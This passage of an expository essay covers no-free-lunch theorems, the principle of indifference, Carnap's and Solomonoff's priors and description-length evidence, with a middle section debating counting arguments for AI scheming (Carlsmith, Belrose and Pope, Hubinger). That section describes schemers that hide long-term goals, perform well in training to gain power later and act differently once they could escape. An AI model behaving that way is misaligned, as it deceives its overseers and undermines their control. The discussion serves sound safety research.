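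The perverse learner does better on some targets, but never by much. If its expected error is below the sensible learner's, the two bounds together imply that the best and worst rules are less than 0.3 percentage points apart and that its lead is at most 0.3 points. The sensible learner can lead by 100 points, but the averages are still equal because structured targets are so rare. Wolpert notes that one algorithm may do vastly better than another on a few targets and slightly worse on a great many.

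With a million examples, the class could contain about 10^2,171 functions and the learner's error would still be within five percentage points of the best function's. But if the class contains all 2^(2^40) functions, the bound exceeds 600, which guarantees nothing because error cannot be greater than 1.

The bound does not determine which class to choose. Ebtekar and colleagues show this with a simple transformation. Given any function g, such as a patternless table, they reverse the answers of all 80 rules at every input where g gives "safe". The resulting 80 functions look random, but the class is as small as before and has exactly the same guarantee. They also prove that the transformation preserves the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures the flexibility of a class by the largest number of inputs on which it can produce every combination of answers. These measures limit the gap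 between a learner's results in training and on new cases, but they do not determine whether the class contains a good approximation to the target.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore distinguish between learners that take only data and learners that also take a class of functions. Empirical risk minimisation is the second kind, and the guarantee compares it with other ways of choosing from the same class. Once the user has fixed the class, the method depends on the data alone, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it. It will then do badly on some targets that it would learn easily with another class.

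Wolpert showed in 1996 that a low error on the training data, a large training set and a small Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension do not together imply that the off-training-set error is probably low. This result is consistent with learning theory, though it may not look it, because the theory's guarantee gives the probability, before the data arrive, that training error and true error will turn out far apart. If the target is a uniform draw, the probability that any of the 80 rules fits a million different examples is less than 1 in 10^300,000. If one did, the fit would be a coincidence and the rule would still be wrong on about half of the unseen inputs. The guarantee would still hold, because it allows for rare failures and this one is far rarer than the guarantee requires.

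### What Wolpert takes the theorems to imply

Wolpert studied what one can prove about an algorithm without any assumptions about the target. He did not conclude that learning fails. In a passage from the 1996 paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, he stressed that he was not claiming all algorithms are equivalent in practice, and he attributed the better real-world record of some algorithms to a non-uniform distribution of targets.

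In 2021 Wolpert also rejected the idea that the no-free-lunch theorems rest on a belief in the uniform prior. He calls them "a mathematical tool" for comparing algorithms, and writes that they do not assume that a uniform distribution governs the universe or best represents ignorance. This is hard to reconcile with his 1996 paper, where, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, he defended the uniform distribution as the average case. The mathematics is the same on either view. A uniform average can be used to count targets without assuming anything about how often they occur.

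Wolpert's main message is a version of the theorem that averages over priors instead of targets. If algorithm A does better than algorithm B under some priors over targets, it must do correspondingly worse under the others. This follows from the result for the uniform prior. An even-handed average over all priors favours no function over any other, so the averaged prior is itself uniform, and an algorithm's expected error under the averaged prior is the average of its expected errors under the separate ones. (Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that weighting all priors equally needs as much justification as weighting all targets equally.)

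Wolpert concludes that the fact that real targets are not uniformly distributed gives no reason to use one algorithm rather than another unless we also specify how their distribution departs from uniformity. In the example with 19 inputs, a prior concentrated on straight lines and a prior concentrated on the rival family of cubics are both far from uniform. After the same three observations, one predicts that f(0) is 0 and the other that it is 9.

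## Whether ignorance justifies a uniform prior

A uniform average can be a useful mathematical tool even for someone who doesn't believe that all targets are equally likely. Step 2 of the counting argument, however, depends on the belief that anyone who knows nothing about a function should consider every function equally likely. The usual support for this belief is the principle of indifference, a rule of probability that Pierre-Simon Laplace relied on in the eighteenth century. John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921.

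### The case for indifference

Suppose someone has left a key in one of ten identical drawers and has no idea which. If they gave drawer 3 a higher probability than drawer 7, swapping the numbers on the two drawers would reverse the preference, although nothing they know about the key would have changed. Only equal probabilities, one tenth for each drawer, stay the same however the drawers are numbered. This is a good argument, but it depends on the person's knowledge being the same for every drawer, not on ignorance alone.

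The principle also gives the right answers for dice, cards and coins. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope discount this evidence in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, because people make dice so that each face comes up equally often, and would use some other object for random decisions if ordinary coins were unfair. The principle can fail even for a fair die when applied to a different set of possibilities. A falling die rotates about three axes, and if every final orientation were equally likely, it would almost never come to rest flat on a face.

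### Three heads in a row

If a coin of unknown bias lands heads on its first three tosses, the probability of heads on the fourth depends on which possibilities one treats as equally likely.

Four tosses of a coin have 16 possible sequences. If each has probability 1/16, then after three heads the two remaining sequences are equally likely, and the probability of a fourth head is 1/2. This is a uniform prior over functions that map each toss's number to heads or tails.

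Alternatively, suppose that the coin has some fixed probability p of landing heads, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of three heads is then the average of p³, which is 1/4, and the probability of four heads is the average of p⁴, which is 1/5. After three heads, the probability of another is therefore (1/5)/(1/4) = 4/5. This is an instance of Laplace's rule of succession, which Davidson tried for forecasting AGI.

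A uniform prior over p makes every total number of heads equally likely, so the same result follows from counting totals instead of sequences.

| Heads in four tosses | Number of sequences | Probability of each sequence if all sequences are equally likely | Probability of each sequence if all totals are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
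| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

In the last column, four heads have probability 1/5, and three heads followed by a tail have probability 1/20, so after three heads the odds are four to one in favour of another head.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap compared these two priors in his mid-twentieth-century work on inductive logic. He called a full account of which individuals have which properties a state description, and an account of only how many individuals have each property a structure description. His measure m† gives every state description the same probability. Carnap rejected it because it makes it impossible to learn from experience, since no number of observed heads changes the prediction for the next toss. His preferred measure, m*, gives every structure description the same probability and divides that probability equally among the matching state descriptions.

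Carnap later placed both measures on a continuous scale. After n tosses with h heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(h + λ/2) / (n + λ),

where λ works like a number of imaginary earlier tosses, half of them heads. With λ = 2, three heads in a row give 4/5. With λ = 20, they give 13/23, or about 57%. As λ grows without limit, the answer approaches the 1/2 of m†. Knowing nothing about the coin does not determine λ.

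The argument about the drawers does not settle the matter either. Someone who knows nothing about the coin can reasonably claim that neither reordering the tosses nor swapping heads and tails throughout makes a difference. Both priors have these symmetries. Only the uniform prior over sequences also stays the same if one swaps heads and tails on the fourth toss alone. That symmetry makes heads and tails equally likely on the fourth toss, whatever the first three were. Claiming it assumes that the first three tosses reveal nothing about the fourth, which was supposed to follow from ignorance.

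A uniform prior over functions also implies strong opinions about frequencies. By Hoeffding's inequality, someone who holds it for the mushroom table must be at least 98.8% sure that between 45% and 55% of the 1,024 kinds of mushroom are safe. For a table with twenty features, they must be at least 99.95% sure that the share is between 49.8% and 50.2%. Someone who knew nothing about mushrooms would have no reason to be so confident.

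A uniform prior over totals allows learning about how common an output is, but not about which inputs have it. After 1,000 safe mushrooms in a row, it gives an expected 23.98 safe ones among the other 24, compared with 12 under the uniform prior over functions. But if 500 of the known mushrooms are safe and 500 are not, the prior over totals gives every unseen mushroom a 1/2 probability of being safe, whatever the colour of its gills, even if all 1,000 known mushrooms fit the white-gills rule. The prior also doesn't help someone who tests combinations of features one at a time in search of a safe one, because every order of testing does equally well on average.

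Barnard (2011), in *Determination and the no-free-lunch paradox*, treats the no-free-lunch theorem as a logical paradox, a counterintuitive result that follows correctly from assumptions that seem beyond dispute. Barnard argues that these assumptions conflict in principle with supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), whereas earlier critics had called them unrealistic in practice. Barnard also argues that the uniform prior has unwelcome consequences beyond the theorem. Collecting labelled examples of mushrooms, for instance, makes sense only if they bear on the unlabelled ones, and the uniform prior rules this out from the start.

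A defender of the prior could reply that learning may be hopeless for an ignorant person, however unwelcome that is. The coin example answers this better than an appeal to consequences, because the prior over totals is at least as reasonable a way to express ignorance, and someone who starts from it can learn.

### Bertrand's paradox

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem to which the principle of indifference gives several answers. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Bertrand asked how likely a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

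- If both ends of the chord are random points on the circle, turn the triangle so that one of its corners is at the first end. The chord is longer than a side when its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- If the chord crosses a radius at right angles, at a random point along that radius, it is longer than a side when the point is less than halfway out from the centre. The probability is 1/2.
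- If the midpoint of the chord is a random point inside the circle, the chord is longer than a side when the midpoint lies in an inner circle of half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method is uniform over something, and the word "random" does not determine which one to use. In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued for 1/2 because the problem does not specify the circle's size or position, so the answer should not depend on them. Only the second method meets this condition. Critics reply that Jaynes replaced the problem with a more specific one, roughly throwing long straws at a circle on the floor.

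Other versions have no such symmetry. Suppose a mixture contains at least as much water as wine and at most twice as much. If the ratio of water to wine is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, it is below 1.5 with probability 1/2. If the ratio of wine to water is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1, the same event has probability 2/3.

The uniform prior behind the no-free-lunch theorems has the same weakness when someone offers it as an expression of ignorance. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and here a program has to classify each cube from some of its other properties. If there are two classes, one for sides of up to 1 cm and one for longer sides, a uniform prior over functions gives any unseen cube a probability of 1/2 of being in the smaller class. If the program instead sorts the cubes by face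 area into four classes, each 1 cm² wide, the probability of the smallest class is 1/4. With eight classes of volume, each 1 cm³ wide, it is 1/8. The smallest class contains the same cubes in all three cases, since a cube with a side of 1 cm has a face of 1 cm² and a volume of 1 cm³.

Anyone who defends the uniform prior as the absence of assumptions therefore has to choose one description of the problem, because applying the prior to every description leads to contradiction. That choice is itself an assumption, and they need a reason for it.

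The cube example does not show that ignorance permits learning, though. The prior gives the smallest class a different probability under each of the three descriptions, but under all of them the cubes already seen are no evidence about the rest, so the predictions stay fixed. The coin example is a stronger objection to the no-free-lunch reading of ignorance, because its second prior allows observations to change the predictions.

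The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to rescue the principle by restricting it. When one variable explains another, he applies indifference only to the first. A coin's bias explains the sequence of heads and tails, so the uniform prior goes on the bias, which gives the answer 4/5. If the factory casts its cubes from measured amounts of metal, the volume explains the side length, so the uniform prior goes on the volume. For behaviour spaces, the uniform prior goes on whatever produces the functions, such as a physical mechanism or a network's weights, rather than on the functions themselves. Belrose and Pope discuss this proposal but do not accept it. The restriction avoids many of the contradictions, but using it requires knowing which variable explains which, so it is no longer a rule for complete ignorance.

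### Patterns, frequencies and physics

In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz argues for a uniform prior over frequencies and rejects the uniform prior over patterns of outcomes, the same two priors as in the coin example. Wolpert replies that physics supports the prior over patterns.

Wolpert's evidence comes from statistical physics, which treats all microscopic states of an isolated system with the same energy as equally likely. One of his examples is the Ising model, in which many tiny magnets each point up or down. If all their joint states are equally likely, the distribution of the share pointing up is far from uniform, and in the limit of infinitely many magnets, all the probability falls on a single value. The maximum entropy method, which infers a probability distribution from a few known averages, also starts from a uniform prior over patterns. Wolpert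 concludes that Schurz's prior conflicts with thousands of experiments.

These experiments support something narrower than a uniform prior over all patterns. The physicist's distribution covers only states with the same energy, and that restriction can be very informative. Suppose the energy of a ring of 100 magnets requires exactly ten pairs of neighbours to point in opposite directions. Every permitted arrangement is equally likely, yet a magnet points the same way as its neighbour 90% of the time, so someone who sees one magnet can predict the next. Physicists trust this distribution because its predictions come true. That justification rests on evidence rather than ignorance, and it applies to magnets and gases but not to mushrooms. Wolpert does not recommend any single prior for all purposes.

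Schurz's main defence of induction does not depend on a prior over targets. A forecaster follows several prediction methods and gives more weight to those with better records. Under some weighting schemes, the forecaster's average score falls short of the best method's by a margin that shrinks towards zero, whatever the sequence. Wolpert points out that the forecaster's score, averaged over all sequences, is still no better than guessing. Both results hold because in nearly all sequences even the best method is right only about half the time. Wolpert also considers the guarantee weak for real science, where researchers compare only a few theories and seldom switch between them.

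### The uniform average as a zero point

Wolpert uses the uniform average to compare methods, not to express a belief about the world. It is a baseline for showing how much a method depends on its assumptions.

For example, one could predict that the coin will land on whichever side has come up more often. After three heads, this prediction is right in half of the remaining sequences. If all totals are equally likely, it is right with probability 4/5. The extra 30 percentage points come entirely from the prior over totals, so anyone who expects them is relying on that prior or on something like it. Wolpert writes that, because of the theorems, people must look for weak, reasonable assumptions that still allow a learner to do better than guessing.

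This use of uniform averaging is sound, and none of the paradoxes affects it, but it doesn't help the counting argument. The baseline shows what condition a learner's success depends on. It doesn't show whether that condition holds, which is the question step 2 was supposed to answer.

### Counting schemers

In AI, the fullest debate about the principle of indifference concerns schemers. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether ordinary training methods might produce them. He assumes that the models make plans in pursuit of goals. Training rewards such a model for its results over a limited period, called an episode. A schemer wants something beyond the episode, understands that it is in training, and earns a high reward because it expects this to give it, or other AIs, more power later.

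Suppose that training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. To do well, a non-schemer has to want something fairly specific, such as coins during the episode, something closely correlated with coins, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as a world full of lighthouses, because nearly any such goal could give it a reason to collect coins for now. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that earn a high reward. The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, is that SGD will therefore probably select a schemer.

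Carlsmith does not endorse the strict version. It would follow if SGD in effect picked uniformly at random from the individual models that perform well, but the kinds of model differ in ways that might affect which one SGD selects. One could also give every model the same probability because one doesn't know which ones SGD favours. Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants nearby for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants hardly matters. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes could spread their probability evenly over restaurants or over cuisines, which is the same choice as the one between sequences and totals.

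Counting can also neglect how strongly training selects among goals. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, yet factories build cars. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can halve the number of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps would then overcome the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But this works only if the steps favour non-schemers. Schemers get a high reward by definition, so reward alone may not separate the two groups unless scheming has some disadvantage, such as the extra computation needed to plan a deception.

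Carlsmith finds the hazy version of the counting argument persuasive, though he calls it "unprincipled and informal". There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good account of why training would avoid it. The number of ways makes scheming a serious hypothesis but does not fix its probability. By contrast, he would not by default give significant weight to the possibility that a model seeks reward because it wants its developers to get a raise, since that requires one odd goal.

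### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning predicts that networks always overfit, and they quantify this parody using a network that learns to add. There are 100 million pairs of numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums, so the behaviour space contains 19,999^100,000,000 functions, or about 10^430,100,828. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit a training set of 992 problems. A function drawn uniformly from those that fit would get about one unseen sum in 19,999 right. Real networks trained on this task do generalise, so SGD cannot be sampling anything close to uniformly from the functions that fit the data.

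Belrose and Pope also construct a hazy version of the parody. The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a network to overfit and still do well in training, so overfitting deserves substantial weight unless there is a good account of why training would avoid it. Many researchers once found this persuasive, but experience has refuted it. Belrose and Pope conclude that both kinds of counting argument rest on the principle of indifference, as do nearly all arguments for taking scheming seriously. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

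Belrose and Pope also consider whether Huemer's restriction could allow the argument about schemers while ruling out the one about overfitting. It might, if a model had an internal "slot" for its goal, and the contents of the slot explained everything the model did. One could then be indifferent between goals but not between behaviours. They doubt that training produces such a slot, because a system that can pursue any goal has to keep a lot of information that its actual task never requires. They think a model learns many habits that depend on context, and that a "goal" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour.

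### Replies to the objection

Carlsmith replied that it was reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability before anyone had the evidence. In his extension of the story about Bob, the town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Bob spent an afternoon playing golf, although counting venues would have favoured a cinema. Carlsmith doubted that this failure should much change anyone's guess about the restaurant.

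Suppose that Bob picks either a venue at random or a type of venue at random, that the two methods are equally likely beforehand, and that he uses the same method for meals and leisure. The initial probability of a Chinese restaurant is then 62%. Golf is nearly four times as probable if Bob picks by type, so learning about the golf lowers the figure to 46%. One failure of counting is therefore evidence against the next count, provided the same process produces both choices, but it does not make the favoured outcome improbable.

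The parallel with overfitting is imperfect for another reason. An overfitted network fails on new examples of the same kind as its training data, so an ordinary test exposes it. A schemer would do well on such a test because it would have the same motive to do well as in training. The fact that networks generalise rules out a uniform draw from behaviours, but it doesn't show which goals lie behind good behaviour. Carlsmith is more interested in whether there is direct evidence that SGD disfavours schemers. Such evidence could quickly outweigh anything that counting suggests.

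A different reply, made by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others in the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay, is that the parody is wrong to count functions. They defended counting programs or network parameters instead. Counting programs automatically favours simple behaviour. Suppose a machine reads a string of 100 random bits as a program and ignores any bits it doesn't need. A rule that takes 10 bits to specify leaves 90 bits free, so 2^90 strings produce it. Only 2^40 strings produce a patternless function that takes 60 bits. The simple rule is therefore about 10^15 times as probable, so this kind of counting predicts generalisation, not overfitting.

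Counting programs does not settle whether to expect schemers, however. One commenter argued that it still favours them, because an instruction to pursue whatever goal is written in a certain part of memory is shorter than one that also specifies helpfulness, and it covers a vast range of arbitrary goals. Another asked what counting still adds once some cases are far more probable than others. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, yet anyone can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

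The measure of simplicity is also in doubt. Carlsmith finds discussions of simplicity in this context "often problematically vague", although Hubinger's notion, the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm, is fairly definite. Belrose and Pope offer another parody, which is weaker than the first. In it, the simplest thing a network could do outside its training data is to give the same answer every time, so simplicity should favour overfitting. But a network that followed the correct rule on the training examples and gave a constant answer elsewhere would need to tell training examples from other inputs, and for 992 scattered addition problems that means storing a long list.

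Some defenders claim that under any reasonable weighting of the possible goals, most goals that produce good performance in training differ from what people want. This argument would avoid Bertrand's paradox, because its conclusion would not depend on how the possibilities are divided up. But nobody in the discussion lists the reasonable weightings or calculates what share of the goals differ under each one. One critic there asks why the same reasoning doesn't also rule out image classifiers and speech synthesis, which work because networks usually generalise in the intended way.

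The critic cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) in which an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level during training, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem. The agent acquired an unintended goal at first, which gives some support to the worry about schemers. But the goal was simple, and a few examples were enough to correct it, although countless stranger goals would also have fitted those examples.

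In 2026, SE Gyges traced the wider argument to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In 2013, Yudkowsky described how badly a superintelligence with "a randomly generated utility function" would turn out. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". SE Gyges reads both as counting arguments about the space of possible minds. Developers train systems on data that people produced and build each one by modifying earlier ones, so they do not draw from that space at random.

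Yudkowsky's claim that some possible mind combines great intelligence with a given goal survives this criticism, because it is about which minds are possible and needs no probabilities. SE Gyges accepts it as roughly right. Calling something "vanishingly unlikely" does require a probability distribution, and the size of the space of possible minds doesn't provide one. But the fact that developers work step by step from human data doesn't show that the resulting systems are safe either, and SE Gyges grants that careless developers could still cause a disaster.

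### When a count gives a probability

A counting argument is sound when the process that selects the outcome is known to be roughly uniform over the cases counted. For example, there are 26^12, or about 10^17, strings of twelve letters. If a program picks one at random as a password, an attacker with a billion guesses has about a 1 in 100 million chance of finding it. If a person makes up the password, the number of possible strings is the same, but a billion carefully chosen guesses may well include it.

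"Roughly" can allow a large bias. Suppose there are N cases, that S of them have some property, and that the process makes no case more than r times as probable as a uniform draw would. The probability of getting a case with the property is then at most r × S/N, which is small whenever r is small compared with N/S. If a faulty program made some passwords a thousand times too likely, the attacker would still succeed at most about once in 100,000 attempts.

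For behaviour spaces, the bias can be as large as the ratio, as with the machine that wires up 50 gates at random. The addition network departs from uniformity by an even larger factor. Counts of functions therefore provide practically no information about what such processes produce.

Nobody knows how large the bias towards some goals over others is, or even how to list the possible goals. Two goals may correspond to very different numbers of weight settings, and training may favour one over the other for unrelated reasons. The strict counting argument therefore lacks the premise it needs. The hazy version is a fair reason to investigate scheming, but it can't be used to estimate how likely scheming is.

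The failure of the strict argument also does not justify the figure of 0.1%, because rejecting a bad reason for thinking that something is likely does not make it unlikely. To argue that scheming is unlikely, Belrose and Pope rely on evidence about what training favours. They note, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically on a subtle cue that it could now escape. This is the right kind of evidence, because it concerns the process that selects the model. But they present it only in outline, and a tendency towards smooth functions is far from enough to establish a probability of one in a thousand.

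## Which patterns the world supplies and which a learner should expect

Rejecting the uniform prior over functions leaves open what should replace it. Researchers can partly measure whether a prior fits the targets that people want to learn, because compressing a dataset puts an upper limit on its description length. It is harder to settle whether anyone is justified in adopting that prior before seeing the data.

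### Measuring the description length of real data

Goldblum and colleagues compressed two large datasets with bzip2, an ordinary compression program, and included the decompression program in the compressed size. A collection of Amazon reviews came to 393.2 MB, and LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, came to 8.36 GB. If the datasets were drawn uniformly from all datasets of their size, the probabilities of compressing them this much would be below 10^-1,292,913,987 and 10^-47,632,711,550, respectively. An inefficient file format could explain some of the reduction, so they also shuffled the data at random and compressed them again. The compressed sizes grew to 836.7 MB and 9.69 GB, so much of the reduction came from the order of the contents.

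These results concern inputs, but the no-free-lunch theorems are about the outputs, or labels, paired with them. For example, reviews could be written in orderly English and still have random ratings. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also used trained networks to compress the labels.

A network that classifies inputs usually gives a probability to each possible label. A standard method called arithmetic coding can then store the correct label in about −log2 q bits, where q is the probability that the network gave it. Whoever decodes the labels also needs the network, so its own description counts towards the total:

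bits for all labels ≤ Σ −log2 p(y | x) + K(p) + 2 log2 K(p) + c.

The sum runs over the dataset, p(y | x) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label y of input x, K(p) is the network's description length, and c is a small constant.

For example, the image collection CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. Listing the labels directly takes 50,000 × log2 10, or about 166,000 bits. If a network gave every correct label a probability of 0.8, the labels would take about 16,000 bits. The program that rebuilds the network takes about 2.5 kB, or 20,000 bits. The weights can therefore take up to about 130,000 bits before this encoding becomes longer than the direct list. To keep the weights that small, Goldblum and colleagues trained only a few thousand numbers, from which the program reconstructs all the weights, and stored those numbers at low precision.

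The method greatly compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and most of the tabular datasets the researchers tried, which consist of rows of features, like the mushroom table. They had balanced the classes in the tables, so none of the compression came from one label being more common than the others. Few labelings have short descriptions, so these labels were almost certainly not drawn uniformly at random. The researchers also prove that if labels are drawn this way, then with high probability no classifier can beat guessing on a large dataset unless its own description is also large.

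The evidence comes from datasets that people chose to collect, usually because they expected the features to predict the labels, so it is not a random sample of all possible problems. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that the finding may not hold for every dataset. Their figures are upper limits on description length, so the true lengths may be much lower.

### Networks outside their own field

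If useful targets tend to have short descriptions, a learner built for one field might work in another. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. They turned each row of a table into an image, with one pixel for each feature, and trained the networks on tasks such as predicting flight delays and clicks on advertisements. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relationship, so the design's assumptions about pictures don't hold, but the networks still predicted well on new rows.

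They explain this with a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the network's description length in bits and n is the number of examples. This resembles the earlier guarantee for a restricted class of rules, but the penalty now depends on the description of the chosen network instead of the size of the class. With a million examples and a 10,000-bit network, the gap is at most 5.9 percentage points with 99% probability. On the tabular data, the bound came close to the actual test error. It explains why a compressible network that fits the data generalises, but not why training finds one.

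Their next experiment measured the probability that language models assigned to number sequences. The sequences came from short formulas built from addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For instance, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially as its shortest formula got longer. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, had a stronger bias towards simple sequences than much smaller ones.

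GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also generated sequences of 100 binary symbols with the older GPT-2, both before and after training. They measured complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces the sequence when repeated. Uniform random sequences had an average complexity of 98.36. Untrained GPT-2 models averaged about 98.0, and trained ones between 46.3 and 60.8, depending on their size. With 100,000 sequences per model, chance cannot explain the difference between 98.36 and 98.0, but the difference is so small that about four constant sequences in every thousand would produce it. The measure detects only repetition, so the digits of π would count as complex.

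A learner can prefer simple functions without excluding complicated ones. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network with a large one and penalised reliance on the large one. On CIFAR-10, the small network alone scored 93.8%, the large one alone 72.0%, and the combination 93.9%. On ImageNet, a much bigger collection, the small network scored 69.8%, while the large one and the combination both scored 81.1%. The combination did less well on CIFAR-100, where it scored 72.0% and the small network scored 75.2%.

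### The Solomonoff prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that favours every kind of computable pattern at once. Its construction starts with a universal machine, which can run any program. The machine reads its program bit by bit and writes output that it cannot later erase. Fair coin tosses supply the program. A particular program of L bits then comes up with probability 2^-L, so each extra bit halves its weight. The prior probability of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* writes this as

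M(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(p),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p up to the last bit the machine had read when it finished writing x.

A toy language shows how these weights affect predictions about mushrooms. The first five bits of a program specify one of the 20 single-feature rules. The next bit is 0 if the program ends there and 1 if an exception follows. Each exception uses ten bits to specify which of the 1,024 rows has its answer reversed, and one more bit to show whether another exception follows. Exceptions must be listed in numerical order. The white-gills rule takes six bits and has weight 1/64. The same rule with one exception takes 17 bits and has weight 1/131,072, so the shorter program has 2,048 times the weight.

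This language has a program for each of the 2^1024 tables, although a typical patternless table needs more than 400 exceptions. Suppose that all 1,000 known mushrooms fit the white-gills rule. The programs that still fit are, in effect, that rule with or without exceptions among the 24 unseen mushrooms, because any other rule would need at least 488 exceptions among the known ones. The probability that a given unseen mushroom breaks the rule is then 1/2,049, compared with 1/2 under the uniform prior. The probability that all 24 follow it is 98.8%, compared with 1 in 16,777,216 under the uniform prior.

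The full prior uses a universal language, so it also covers patterns that the toy language handles badly. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives its main property:

M(x) ≥ 2^-K(ρ) × ρ(x)

for every prior ρ in a wide class that includes all computable ones, where K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program for ρ. This limits how far M can fall behind. A predictor's log loss is −log2 of the probability it gave to what happened, added up over all its predictions. If ρ has a 500-bit program, M loses at most 500 bits more than ρ does, however long the sequence. Someone who predicts a million yes/no outcomes with the uniform prior loses a million bits.

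Lattimore and Hutter prove that learners do not all have the same expected error under this prior. They fix the number of unseen inputs and let the table grow. Their learner predicts 1 if every known output is 1, and otherwise gives whichever constant answer has the lower expected error. The constant function "always 1" has a short program, so its probability stays above some fixed level however large the table is. Functions that give 1 on all the known inputs but not on all the unseen ones need longer descriptions as the table grows, to specify where the change comes, and their total probability shrinks towards zero. In a large enough table, the learner's expected error is therefore below one half. They call this result "extremely weak" because it does not establish how far below.

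A learner that chooses the simplest function consistent with the data has a stronger guarantee. If it knows the target's values on a small, randomly chosen share θ of n inputs, its error rate on the rest is at most about 2K/(nθ), where K is the length of the target's description in bits, provided the inputs themselves are easy to describe. For a 100-bit target and a million inputs, a tenth of them known, this bound is 0.2%. The full bound includes constants of perhaps 100 to 500 bits each, which raise it to nearly 1%. For the mushroom table, the constants alone make the bound useless.

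The training inputs also have to be varied. Lattimore and Hutter describe a task with 16 inputs, the four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, in which the correct output is the first bit. If a learner sees only the first eight strings, every correct output it sees is 0. The simplest function that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight strings, even though the target function is nearly as simple.

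### Simple in which language?

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* presents Solomonoff's method as assuming only "some structure in the environment", without specifying which type. But a change to the toy language reverses the learner's predictions. If the first five bits instead name the same 20 rules with their answers reversed on the 24 unseen rows, the ordinary white-gills rule needs 24 exceptions, while the version that changes on those rows takes six bits. After the same 1,000 observations, the learner assigns probability 2,048/2,049 to each unseen mushroom breaking the ordinary rule.

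Any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if a prior gives x the probability ν(x), there is a code that describes x in about log2(1/ν(x)) bits. The strings the prior favours are then exactly the ones with short descriptions, which is why Ebtekar and colleagues call simplicity "a catch-all term for any possible preference". In this sense even the uniform prior has a simplicity bias, with a code that gives every table a description of the same length.

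The problem remains even if the choice is restricted to universal languages, because for any fixed amount of data someone can pick a universal machine that favours whichever continuation they like. Most people would call the language with the reversed rules contrived, judging it by a standard of simplicity from outside the language.

### Favouring what a learner can reach

Ebtekar and colleagues give up the search for an absolute standard and ask what a learner can reach from the information it already has. Someone sharing the text of *Hamlet* can send the whole play, a compressed file, a download command, or just the title if the recipient has a copy. The shorter the directions the recipient needs, the more accessible the text is. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything a learner already has, including its languages and software, its "information vantage point".

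In the mathematics, q stands for this information, and programs can consult it. M^q(x) is the probability that a random program with access to q produces output beginning with x. A learner that predicts with M^q does not have to compete with every conceivable method. A program that contains next year's sports results would predict them perfectly, but nobody can write it now. Their theorem states that for any rival program p and any sequence x,

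L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I^q(p : x) + c.

L is total log loss, and c depends only on the reference machine. I^q(p : x) is how many bits shorter the description of x becomes when p is available in addition to q. The left-hand side is the learner's regret, the extra loss from not using the rival.

In the proof, a random program with access to p can run p, so M with access to p gives x at least a fixed fraction of the probability that p gives it. Giving M access to q as well lowers M's probability for x by at most another constant factor. The regret is therefore at most a constant plus the logarithm of the factor by which x becomes more probable when p is available as well as q, which is the right-hand side.

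Suppose x records 1,000 coin tosses and the rival's code contains all the results. The rival loses nothing and M^q loses about 1,000 bits, so the regret equals the information about the tosses in the rival's code. A second theorem shows that no short program can reliably produce such a rival, even with random numbers. A rival that contains 1,000 unrelated random bits has no advantage.

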